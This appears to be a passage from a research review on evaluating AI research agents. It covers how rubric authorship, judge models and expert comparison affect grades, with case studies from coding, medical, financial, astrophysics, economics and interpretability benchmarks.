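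People also seem to agree more easily when they have an official answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three people and three models graded essays from the Thai bar examination. On one essay, the people agreed that the conclusion was correct but gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, while the models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The candidate had left out a decisive legal citation, and the marking rules didn't specify whether this made the reasoning unusable or merely imperfect. A rule about missing citations would probably have brought the graders' scores closer, but whoever wrote it would have had to choose between these two views, and someone else might have chosen differently.

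The criteria can matter a great deal when there is no official answer. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) describes rubrics for judging sets of search results. In 2,000 comparisons between two sets, a model with the full rubric chose the same set as people did 79.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% without a rubric. Agreement fell by 6.5 points without the criteria that penalise faults, by 5.0 without the detailed sub-criteria, and by only 0.3 without the weights. These results are consistent with Lin's, because Lin measured agreement between models, not with people, and used judges that mostly had an official answer.

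### Rewording and reversing criteria

Clearer wording can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade short texts and identified the rubric clauses on which they disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human grades. On news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of graders, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set beforehand. Benchmark designers who edit a rubric until their judges agree could therefore think they have improved it when they have only made the judges grade more alike.

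A judge that gives stable verdicts may still be ignoring the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers and left the answers unchanged, so a judge that was using the criterion should have reversed its verdict. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A second small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Current frontier judges are far more capable, so these figures don't show how they would perform.

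### A different rubric for the same task

One question in SWE Atlas asks why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up the faulty conditions, sent four test replies and recorded where each one went, including one that reached the wrong user. The model failed because the rubric also required a test in which the address matched no contact. Another competent rubric author might have considered that test optional for a question about misdirected replies. Repeating the grading would almost certainly give the same result, since a grader can easily see that the test is missing. Researchers need a second rubric to find out how much the result depends on the rubric author's choice.

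Gerek and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate three rubrics for each of 100 coding tasks, using the same prompt each time. The model explored the software from before the fault was fixed, then wrote about ten weighted yes-or-no criteria per rubric. GPT-5.4 graded each of four patches per task five times under every rubric, without running the code.

When the rubric stayed the same, a patch's score had an average standard deviation of 0.020 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between rubrics was 0.081, about four times as large. Gerek and colleagues averaged the five runs before comparing the rubrics, so little of this second figure is random variation in the judge. The three sets of rubrics were also nearly identical in average length and in how they divided weight among types of criteria. Most of the difference must therefore have come from the particular criteria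 the model chose.

Variation of this size could easily change a pass to a fail. Suppose the pass mark is 0.70 and a patch's average score over many possible rubrics is 0.75. If its scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.081, the patch would fail under about 27% of the rubrics.

Over a whole benchmark, much of the variation averages out, though a bias that one author brought to every rubric would not. If the deviations were independent between tasks, the mean score over 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 0.008. Gerek and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment. The probability that a patch that passed a task's software tests would score higher than one that failed them was 0.84, 0.84 and 0.82 for the three sets of rubrics. However, any two sets gave the same order for the four patches on only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks.

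The factor of four comes from comparing new rubrics with repeated runs of one judge, not with a change of judge. Even raising the judge's reasoning effort from none to medium moved the average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. This fits Lin's finding that effort matters when the judge has no official answer, since this judge never saw the official fix. The factor could be larger if people wrote the rubrics. One model working from one prompt wrote all three, whereas two experts may differ in their training and their views about what matters.

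The model that wrote the rubrics didn't see the official fix either, only how many lines the fix changed. This helped in some cases. In one Django task, the hidden tests required the exact text "0-0-0", which the task description never mentioned. Nine patches that handled the fault in another reasonable way failed the tests but got full marks under the rubric.

Patches that resembled the official fix still scored higher on the rubrics. Among patches that passed the tests, those similar to the official fix averaged 0.872, and those written differently averaged 0.777. The gap was widest on criteria about which parts of the code to change. Gerek and colleagues attribute it to criteria that describe how the official fix worked instead of what any correct fix must do. The official fixes were public before the model was trained, so it may have memorised some of them. Patches close to the official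 fix may also be better in ways that the tests don't measure.

### A rubric cut down to one source

The closest experiment on research agents removed criteria rather than writing new ones. Wang and colleagues collected the questions that analysts address in 3,079 financial reports and combined them into 99 rubrics, one for each type of research. A typical rubric has about nine questions, each divided into many yes-or-no checks. Each task took its topic from one of the reports. Wang and colleagues then kept only the questions that the task's report addressed and recalculated the agents' scores from the existing verdicts, so the judge's random variation couldn't affect the comparison.

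As controls, they removed the same number of questions at random. A stricter control also kept the same mix of common questions (those that most reports of that type address) and less common ones. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| Questions kept | Change in mean score | Kendall's tau with the full ranking | Tasks with a new leader |
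|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the task's source report | +10.5 points | 0.60 | 50% |
| Random, same number | +1.2 points | 0.81 | 45% |
| Random, same number and mix | +5.6 points | 0.74 | not given |

Relying on one source changed the winner on 50% of tasks (last column), but random cuts of the same size changed it on 45%. The random cuts mostly gave values between 38% and 52%, so 50% is within the range that chance alone would produce. With ten agents, several of them close together, and only about nine questions per task, removing any large part of the rubric will often put a different agent first. The 50% figure is good evidence that results on single tasks are fragile, but not that the choice of source causes the changes.

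The source had a clearer effect on the scores, which rose by 10.5 points, more than in any of the 200 random cuts of either kind. About half of the rise came from the mix of questions, because a single report tends to cover the common ones, which the agents also answered better. The rest may have arisen because a task based on a report leads agents toward the analyses in that report. The effect on the overall ranking is less certain. A tau of 0.60 means that 36 of the 45 pairs of agents kept their order, and some of the stricter random cuts produced a tau just as low.

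Wang and colleagues also built smaller rubrics from reports chosen at random. With one report for each type of research, the overall leader changed in 24% of draws, compared with 7% when the rubrics were cut at random to the same size. With three reports, the leader never changed. Ten reports covered 96% of the questions and gave almost the same ranking as the full rubrics (tau 0.95). Combining several authors' views therefore removed most of the dependence on any one author, at least in this field. The experiment can't show how much would change if each author also wrote the criteria, because every version used the same wording and standards for a pass.

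Stable grading under one rubric thus does not show that another competent author would have written the same rubric. A direct test would have two experts independently write rubrics for the same research tasks, then grade the same agents' answers under both. None of these experiments did that with human authors.

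## Comparisons of rubric grades with expert judgement

To check an automated grader against expert judgement, researchers usually ask experts to apply an existing rubric to a sample of answers, deciding criterion by criterion whether each answer meets it. The automated grader applies the same rubric to the same answers, and the researchers measure how closely its verdicts match the experts'. If two experts grade every answer, the researchers can also measure how closely the experts match each other. Researchers rarely ask two experts to write rubrics for the same task.

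Several of these studies report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, with the experts' verdicts taken as correct. A grader therefore can't do well by always giving the most common verdict. Random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and about 0.33 with three.

### Expert-written criteria for research reports

Sharma and colleagues compared rubric grades with expert judgement for agents that write research reports. Their benchmark has 101 tasks with 2,593 criteria in total, and took more than 2,800 hours of human work. One expert wrote each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them and revised them with the first, and a third made a final independent check. They did not use language models to suggest criteria, because a model's draft can anchor the people who review it. The experts had strong scientific or technical backgrounds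 and skill in designing tasks. They chose topics they knew, but were not necessarily specialists.

Nine people graded 303 reports, one from each of three commercial agents on every task. When criteria could only be met or not met, the three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had macro-F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 against the human verdicts. Adding a "partially satisfied" option lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues put the judges at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people, which implies a human macro-F1 of nearly 0.9. The judges matched people better on mandatory criteria than on optional ones, and did slightly worse on criteria about citations and combining information from several sources.

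Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the agents any better. The three agents finished in the same order either way, and the gap between first and last was 11.1 points with partial credit and 12.8 without it. Allowing partial credit also lowered the judges' macro-F1 by about 18 points, but that figure overstates the loss of agreement, because guessing scores lower with three possible verdicts than with two. With two verdicts, the judges covered on average 46% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. The same share with three verdicts would give a macro-F1 of about 0.64, and they averaged 0.55. If the verdicts were equally common, about half of the fall is a real loss of agreement.

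Macro-F1 also treats every disagreement as equally serious, although some affect the score more than others. For example, if an expert marks a criterion with a weight of 4 "partially satisfied" and a judge marks it "satisfied", their scores differ by 2 points with partial credit. The binary version counts the expert's verdict as "not satisfied", so the scores differ by 4. If the judge had instead chosen "not satisfied", the binary version would have hidden the disagreement. Finer partial credit can therefore reduce agreement on individual verdicts without making the total score less accurate. To find out which scheme gives more accurate totals, researchers would need to compare experts' and judges' total scores under both.

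Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the criteria affects agreement. Many criteria include short examples in brackets, such as a study that a good report might cite. For one comparison, a language model removed these examples and left the other words unchanged. For another, a model expanded each criterion into a sentence of about 100 words by adding definitions, examples and facts. The table gives one judge's macro-F1 against the human verdicts. This judge's figures match those of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main test.

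| Reports and grading | Examples removed | Criteria with examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, binary | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini, binary | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI, binary | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Perplexity, three options | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Gemini, three options | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| OpenAI, three options | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

Examples raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.6 points. The paper's text gives a gain of 3 to 4 points for binary grading, but its results show 1.2 to 2.8. The model's expansion lowered agreement by 15.0 to 21.6 points, leaving the judge little better than guessing.

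The judge may have read the longer criteria correctly. The model was instructed to add facts that an answer should cover, so an expanded criterion could require more than the original. If the human graders used the original wording, a judge that correctly applied the expanded version would disagree with them, because the expansion had changed the test instead of clarifying it.

Longer reports tended to score higher. The correlations were about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents, so length accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in their scores. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800, and the agents' scores followed the same order. Some of this link is probably legitimate, because a longer report has room to meet more criteria, but the judges might also favour length for its own sake. Sharma and colleagues say that separating the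 two explanations would require an experiment that varied length while holding content constant.

### Five ways to automate a rubric

Macro-F1 ignores how far apart two grades are. The research organisation RAND used a measure that takes this into account. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, calculated the average difference between an automated grade and the expert grade, as a percentage of the grading scale. They compared total grades, not verdicts on single criteria, and tested five methods:

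- The single-rubric method gives the model the whole rubric and asks for a grade in one call.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method judges each required item in a separate call and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split a general rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for instructions that reduce errors on artificial examples.

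The four datasets were 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 written answers about biology techniques, and 70 attempts by agents to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software. The last is the closest to agentic research. Five models did the grading. The table gives the average errors of GPT-4.1. Its third column shows results from the list-of-items method for the biology answers and DNA orders, and from criteria decomposition for the other two datasets.

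| Dataset | Single rubric | Separate items or subcriteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

Across the five models and four datasets, the single rubric had the lowest or joint-lowest error in 15 of 20 cases. Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, especially on the essays and biology answers. The optimised prompts were erratic, and on harmful requests their error was 46.9% with GPT-4.1 but 11.6% with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimiser fitted the prompts too closely to its artificial examples.

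They report that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but they compared it with weaker graders, not with the other four methods. They used Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, as the comparison on harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 nano on DNA orders. The choice of model could therefore account for much of the improvement.

Judging items separately seemed to help weaker models. On the biology answers, it reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many requirements at once. All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so developers using current models would need to test this again.

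A small pilot compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special expertise. Three administrative assistants graded essays with an average error of 15.9%, and three research assistants graded biology answers with an error of 18.7%. After adjusting for differences between graders, Dev and colleagues estimated that the model's error was 3 points lower on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology. Only the essay difference was statistically significant. The model also cost less than a thousandth as much. These results support using a model in place of untrained graders, but they don't show how it compares with a single expert. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to check their graders against experts before using them.

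### Earlier tests in machine learning and medicine

*PaperBench* (2025) describes a benchmark in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the replicated paper's authors, who also supplied notes to clarify details the paper had left open. The rubrics are trees that divide each main result into smaller requirements, with 8,316 in total at the lowest level. Grading one submission by hand took an expert tens of hours, so the benchmark uses a language model as the grader.

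To test the judge, the researchers took partial replications of five papers and graded every requirement by hand. Against these grades, OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 scored 0.84 at $830 per submission, GPT-4o scored 0.73, and random verdicts scored 0.49. The test replications were either new or adapted from the papers' original code, so agents' submissions may be harder or easier to grade. The judge also reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant to a requirement. If the correct code is in another file, the judge could mark the requirement as unmet even if it interprets the criterion correctly.

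HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, tests answers in medical conversations rather than agents' research, but it has more expert grading to draw on. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated HealthBench's grader test on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1's grades had a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians' grades, close to the original result of 0.709. The physicians' agreement with each other was lower, at 0.681.

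A grader can match experts better than they match each other because each expert makes separate mistakes. In a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, found that pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria (Cohen's kappa 0.51). If each physician is right with probability q and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

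q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.756 gives q of about 0.86. A perfect grader would then match each physician 86% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the physicians match each other. Agreement between physicians is therefore not an upper limit for a grader. But a grader that shares the physicians' common mistakes would also match them often, so a high figure doesn't prove it is more accurate than they are.

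### Checking the criteria

In all these tests, the experts and the model used the same criteria, so researchers have to check separately whether those criteria are right. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of 300 tasks in which agents operate office software, work with images and video, or advise simulated clients. Two senior PhD students in computer science independently reviewed the rubrics of 180 tasks and then settled their disagreements.

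They judged that the rubric matched the ability it was meant to measure in 170 tasks (94.4%) and covered the main conditions for success in 173 (96.1%). In 175 tasks (97.2%), the grader had access to the evidence the criteria required. Most of the remaining faults were unclear boundaries for partial credit or criteria with vague scope.

A sound criterion is useless if the grader can't see whether the agent met it. Ye and colleagues compared their full grading system, which reads software logs and the agent's final files, with a language model that judged mainly from the conversation. The model missed 44% of the safety violations that the full system found. Two people reviewed the disputed cases with all the evidence but without knowing which system had flagged them. They confirmed all 12 disputed safety violations and 13 of 15 disputed failures to recover from software errors.

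The rubric audit was less suited to finding criteria that reject valid approaches. Its question about coverage would reveal missing requirements but not unnecessary ones. The auditors might have noticed unnecessary requirements when they considered whether the rubric matched the task, but this would often take knowledge of the field. The benchmark includes consultations on labour law, clinical pharmacy and earthquake-resistant design, and computer scientists might not know every acceptable answer in these fields.

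Ye and colleagues found that the benchmark's judges gave exactly the same score as people on 95% of 300 rubric items. This agreement doesn't fix the 10 tasks whose rubrics didn't match the ability the tasks were meant to test.

*NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 72 tasks about running language models efficiently on particular hardware. Some agents could call a simulator to estimate the speed of a configuration. An audit of the benchmark removed six criteria because they gave credit for calling a tool rather than for using evidence correctly.

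With such a criterion, an agent that found a reliable published measurement would lose points for not running a simulation, while one that ran a simulation could earn them even if it misread the result. In a separate experiment on 36 tasks that needed no simulation, forcing agents to call the simulator reduced the average quality of their answers from 0.68 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The deleted criteria could therefore have raised the scores of agents whose answers had got worse.

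Guha Neogi and colleagues also had two researchers grade 36 responses. On this small sample, the automated judges agreed with the researchers almost as closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77) as the researchers agreed with each other (0.79).

### Criteria tied to one term or method

A criterion can also penalise valid work by naming one term or method when others would do. For example, the invented rubric for the attention-head task gives three of its ten points for "switching the head off and observing the result". Another standard way to test whether a head causes a behaviour is to replace the head's output with the output it produces on a different sentence and observe the change. An agent that did this and met every other criterion would score 0.7 instead of 1.0.

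The examples below are also constructed. The right-hand column rewrites each criterion around the claim that it was meant to check.

| Criterion tied to a term or method | Valid answer that it rejects | Criterion written around the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off layer 9, head 6 | Replaces the head's output with its output from another sentence | Shows, by changing only this head, that it contributes to copying names |
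| Uses the word "haploinsufficiency" | "One working copy of the gene does not make enough protein" | Explains that losing one copy causes the disease because the other makes too little protein |
| Applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction | Uses another correction suited to the same analysis | Limits false discoveries from testing many genes at once |

The rewritten criteria still exclude weak answers. The first requires an intervention, so an agent that only observed that the head was active during copying would not meet it. That observation would satisfy a vaguer version, such as "provides evidence that the head matters". A good criterion leaves the method open but states what the method must establish.

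The drawback of this flexibility is that the grader must know whether an unfamiliar method is suitable. Examples can help. Sharma and colleagues tell their judge that the examples in a criterion are correct but not exhaustive, and that it should use its own judgement about other answers. Guha Neogi and colleagues had four researchers list acceptable alternatives and critical errors for each task. With either approach, the grader may still fail to recognise a valid method that nobody anticipated.

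A criterion can fairly require a method if the task asked for it, just as it can require a stated format. Many criteria in a replication benchmark such as *PaperBench* meet this condition, because using the paper's own method is part of the task.

Hisada and colleagues, who adapted HealthBench for Japan, took 79 conversations whose criteria sometimes assumed the drugs, guidelines or services of another country. A plain translation into Japanese kept these assumptions. For example, a criterion could require an emergency number that doesn't work in Japan, or a type of heparin (a drug that prevents blood clots) that isn't the appropriate choice there. An answer with the right advice for a Japanese patient would then lose credit.

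Physicians revised the criteria using drafts from GPT-5.5, and an automated judge graded responses from 18 models under both versions. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the revised criteria, whereas regrading without revision changed 7.3%. The revisions therefore changed roughly one verdict in ten beyond the judge's ordinary variation. Some revisions only clarified wording or repaired other faults, so the assumptions about countries do not explain all of these changes. On negative criteria adapted to Japan, wrongful penalties fell by 7.1 percentage points.

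The effect on the leaderboard was much smaller. The average score moved by less than 3 points, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.817, so about 139 of the 153 pairs of models kept their order. A developer who looked only at the ranking could easily miss the faulty criteria.

Substituting local names was not always enough. One criterion penalised a statement about the ingredients of a cough syrup sold in Italy. The equivalent product in Japan has different ingredients, so a criterion with only the brand name replaced would have penalised a true statement. The adapters had to identify the error the original criterion was meant to catch, then write a criterion for the corresponding error in Japan.

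The specialists adopted GPT-5.5's proposals for 80.7% of the criteria and wrote only 4.4% from scratch. Model-expanded criteria did damage in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, but the procedure there was very different. Sharma and colleagues gave the expanded criteria straight to the judge, whereas here GPT-5.5 searched for Japanese sources and cited them, one specialist reviewed every proposal, and two more physicians checked the result.

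### Agreement on a flawed criterion

Experts and models that share a rubric can agree perfectly and still be wrong, just as two exact-match programs with the same answer key can. Suppose that 1,000 agents answer a question correctly and 100 of them use a valid method that the rubric doesn't allow. Every grader who follows the rubric exactly will reject the same 100 answers, a false-negative rate of 10%. Agreement between the graders would not reveal this error, and the human comparison in *SWE Atlas* has the same limit.

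Experts can reveal when a rubric marks correct answers wrong if they judge the answers before they see the rubric. They would first decide whether the agent's conclusion is right and its method sound, then grade the same answer against the rubric's criteria. If an answer passes the first judgement but fails the second, a criterion may be too narrow. The experts might still share a preference for one method, so the group should include people who would approach the task differently.

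For some criteria, researchers can also check the facts directly. Guha Neogi and colleagues compared 18 of the 22 numerical references in one part of their benchmark with measurements on real hardware. Two did not match, and the researchers revised the tasks.

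## Case studies of agents that reproduce published findings

Reproductions of published findings are the hardest tasks to grade, because the reference answer is another researcher's result, expressed in that researcher's terms and shaped by choices the paper may not report. CORE-Bench gave agents the original code to run. In most of the cases below, agents write their own code or design their own experiments, so they have more ways to reach a sound answer that differs from the published one.

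### Published numbers

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets agents 111 tasks based on 20 astrophysics papers. The agent receives the data and a copy of the paper with the key results masked, and has to compute those results. The papers' authors wrote most of the tasks and set a tolerance for each number, to allow for differences between correct implementations. A task earns credit only if every number falls within its tolerance. Ye and colleagues preferred this to a rubric like the one in *PaperBench* because it is cheaper and needs no subjective judgement.

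One task in an extension of the benchmark requires nine numbers, a median and the two limits of a 90% interval for each of three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each number right, independently of the others, it would get all nine right and pass only 63% of the time. The stored answer lists each peak's median, then the upper limit, then the lower limit, but the published instructions, which are shortened, mention the lower limit first. Unless the full instructions specify the order, an agent could compute all nine numbers correctly and get no credit because it listed them in a different order.

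*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a more forgiving rule to grade agents on 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. Agents receive the data, a description of the methods and blank copies of the tables, but not the code or the results. Each number gets an A if it is within 2% of the published value, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. A number that is further away or has the wrong sign gets an E, and a missing number gets an F. The letters convert to points, from 5 for an A to 0 for an F, and a table's grade is the average over the numbers the agent produced.

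To compare the two rules, suppose a paper reports that free school meals raised attendance by 0.250, or 25 percentage points, and its author sets a tolerance of 0.010.

| Agent's value | Author's tolerance | Letter grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.252 | pass | A |
| 0.262 | fail | B |
| 0.295 | fail | B |
| −0.250 | fail | E |
| 25.0 | fail | E, or A if the grader rescales it |

The two rules' scores differ more when a task has several numbers. If the agent gets two others exactly right and reports 0.262 for this one, it scores zero under the first rule. Under the second, it averages 4.67 points, which rounds to an A for the table. The zero is a false negative if the agent used another standard method, but the A is too generous if it left out some schools by mistake. Both rules use only the number, so they can't distinguish these cases.

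The units problem in the last row of the table also occurs in practice. When Kohler and colleagues looked informally at the largest deviations, most seemed to come from units, such as a paper that reports dollars when its data are in cents. Their grading procedure can rescale a value when it detects an approximate power-of-ten mismatch, but they say that their comparison did not account for these cases. Rescaling would also remove the penalty for an agent's real tenfold error.

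Small values can also produce misleading grades. If a published effect is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.050, a reproduced value of −0.010 gets an E for its sign, although the two differ by less than half a standard error. For published values below 0.001, the procedure switches to absolute differences, so an agent that reports 0.0020 instead of 0.0005 gets an A for a number four times the published value.

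Some agents lost marks because the paper they were reproducing left out a detail. One paper did not specify which version of the F-statistic it reported. An agent that used the version in a standard software library got a D for the table, while one that reconstructed the version used in the paper got a B. In another paper, the agents had to guess which codes in the data stood for support for the Democrats, and the one that guessed wrong also got a D. The first agent calculated a real F-statistic, which arguably fits what the paper described, but the second analysed the wrong group of people, so its numbers were wrong even if the paper's omission was to blame.

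Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace each discrepancy to its cause. The model attributed the largest share to papers' incomplete or incorrect descriptions of their own code. Human auditors confirmed that 49 of 53 sampled discrepancies were meaningful, but they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about another 10. The examples are good evidence that incomplete papers cause mismatches, but the share attributed to each cause is a rough estimate.

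A matching number doesn't prove that the agent did the research. Ye and colleagues took away the agents' ability to run code and made them guess, and OpenAI's o3 still got up to 8.3% of the answers right, compared with its normal score of 16%. A wrong number can also hide partial success. In one task, o3 had to compare models of increasing complexity, and it produced a curve of roughly the right shape with its peak in the wrong place. The reviewing expert wrote that o3 had replicated the "spirit" of the task. The answer was still rightly marked wrong, because o3 had used a different formula from the one in the paper, but a rubric could have recorded what it got right.

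The best 2025 model that Ye and colleagues tested scored 22%, though their abstract says under 20%. Scores on CORE-Bench started at about the same level, so any faults in the tolerances may not show until agents improve.

### Explanations that use different names

Many findings are explanations, which are harder to compare. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains circuits, which are sets of attention heads and other components that together perform a task inside a language model. They chose six circuits already explained in published papers and told the agent which components to study, so it could not lose marks over how it numbered them. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, designed experiments and described what each component did. The same model then sorted components with similar functions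 into named clusters.

The best-known of these circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The original paper calls head 9.9 a "name mover", because it copies the name Mary to the end of the sentence. In one run, the agent called it a "human recipient identification" mechanism. The two labels largely agree in meaning but share no words, so exact-match grading would mark the agent's label wrong.

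A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and ran no experiments, did use the term "name mover" for this head. Haklay and colleagues treat this as a sign of memorisation, since Claude could list the circuit's heads and their functions from memory when asked. A string comparison could therefore have rejected an explanation in new words and accepted one that the model partly remembered. Memory can't fully explain the systems' accuracy, though, because both became substantially less accurate when Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results.

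To compare explanations without relying on names, a judge model, GPT-5, first read each of the agent's descriptions and matched it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it has to choose a match even if the agent's description is vague or wrong. The circuits have between two and seven published clusters, so a random choice would be right half the time on a circuit with two.

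Their second method compares only which components are grouped together, without using the descriptions. The table shows an invented grouping of nine heads from the circuit above. Each cell gives the number of heads that one of the agent's groups shares with a published cluster.

| Agent's group | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
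| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 11.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Hungarian algorithm pairs each group with a different cluster to maximize the total overlap. Here the best pairing matches 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 of the 9 heads. The score would be the same if the agent had named its groups A, B and C.

One-to-one matching penalises an agent that makes finer distinctions than the paper. If the agent split the four S-inhibition heads into two pairs, only one pair could match the published cluster, and the score would fall to 6 out of 9 even if the two pairs behaved differently. The method can also be too easy. In a circuit that compares years, one published cluster contains all eight attention heads and the other contains all four MLPs, so an agent that sorted the components by type would get a perfect score without running any experiment.

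The agent did fairly well on these measures but rarely matched the published explanations completely. The simpler system did about as well. Because the measures compare only final explanations, the agent got no credit for designing experiments to test its hypotheses.

### When the published label is doubtful

Some disagreements raised doubts about the papers. In a circuit from the small model Pythia-160M, researchers had labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the word or word-piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

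That result doesn't clearly refute the label. A passage contains many earlier tokens, so 42% may be far above chance, and the original label described the head's role in one kind of sentence rather than in ordinary text. But an agent could reasonably decline to call this a previous-token head, and a benchmark that used the published label as its answer key would mark that agent wrong.

The same doubt applies to a whole cluster of heads in a second circuit, which tracks which object is in which box. The original paper labelled the cluster's 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to find the correct object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in at least half of the examples, and one did so in just 2%. Some of the others may contribute less directly, but the single label fits them poorly.

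These cases show how an agent can lose marks for contradicting a questionable label. They don't establish how often this happens, because Haklay and colleagues investigated these heads only after the systems' descriptions differed from the published ones. Even the figures for the 40 value fetchers cover only one cluster in one paper. Estimating the frequency would require a random sample of published labels, including ones that the agent reproduced.

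### Testing whether parts are interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's output. One part of a head determines which words it attends to, and another determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each part separately between two heads and use the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change. They take the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

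A good cluster should contain heads that are close to one another and far from the rest. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the head is closer to its own cluster. The table gives the average scores. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which measures how closely this score's ranking of the agent's and the simpler system's groupings matches the ranking from the one-to-one matching score.

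| Circuit | Random groups | Published clusters | Agent, average | Agent, best | Agreement with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

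The published clusters beat random ones everywhere, which suggests the test measures something real. The agent's best grouping beat the published clusters on three circuits, but it was the best of many attempts, so luck probably helped.

On the Pythia circuit, the two scores were almost unrelated. This may be partly because four of the circuit's seven published clusters contain only one head, and a silhouette score can't measure the coherence of a single-head cluster. The test also covers only attention heads, so Haklay and colleagues had to leave out the circuit with MLPs. Two heads in different layers might do the same job and still fail the swap, because each has learned to read the signals available in its own layer.

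The test's biggest limit is that it doesn't assess the agent's written explanations. An agent could group the name movers perfectly, describe them as detecting punctuation, and still get full marks. The test can therefore replace the published clusters as a standard for grouping, but someone still has to check the explanations. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Checklists applied by re-running the research

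Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, check explanations against the code and data behind them. Their grading agent, MechEvalAgent, reruns a project's code and fills in a yes-or-no checklist. The items include whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether a new replication gets within 5% of the original numbers, and whether the finding holds in another model. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Research agents produced 20, including ten that reproduced known findings, and people produced the remaining ten.

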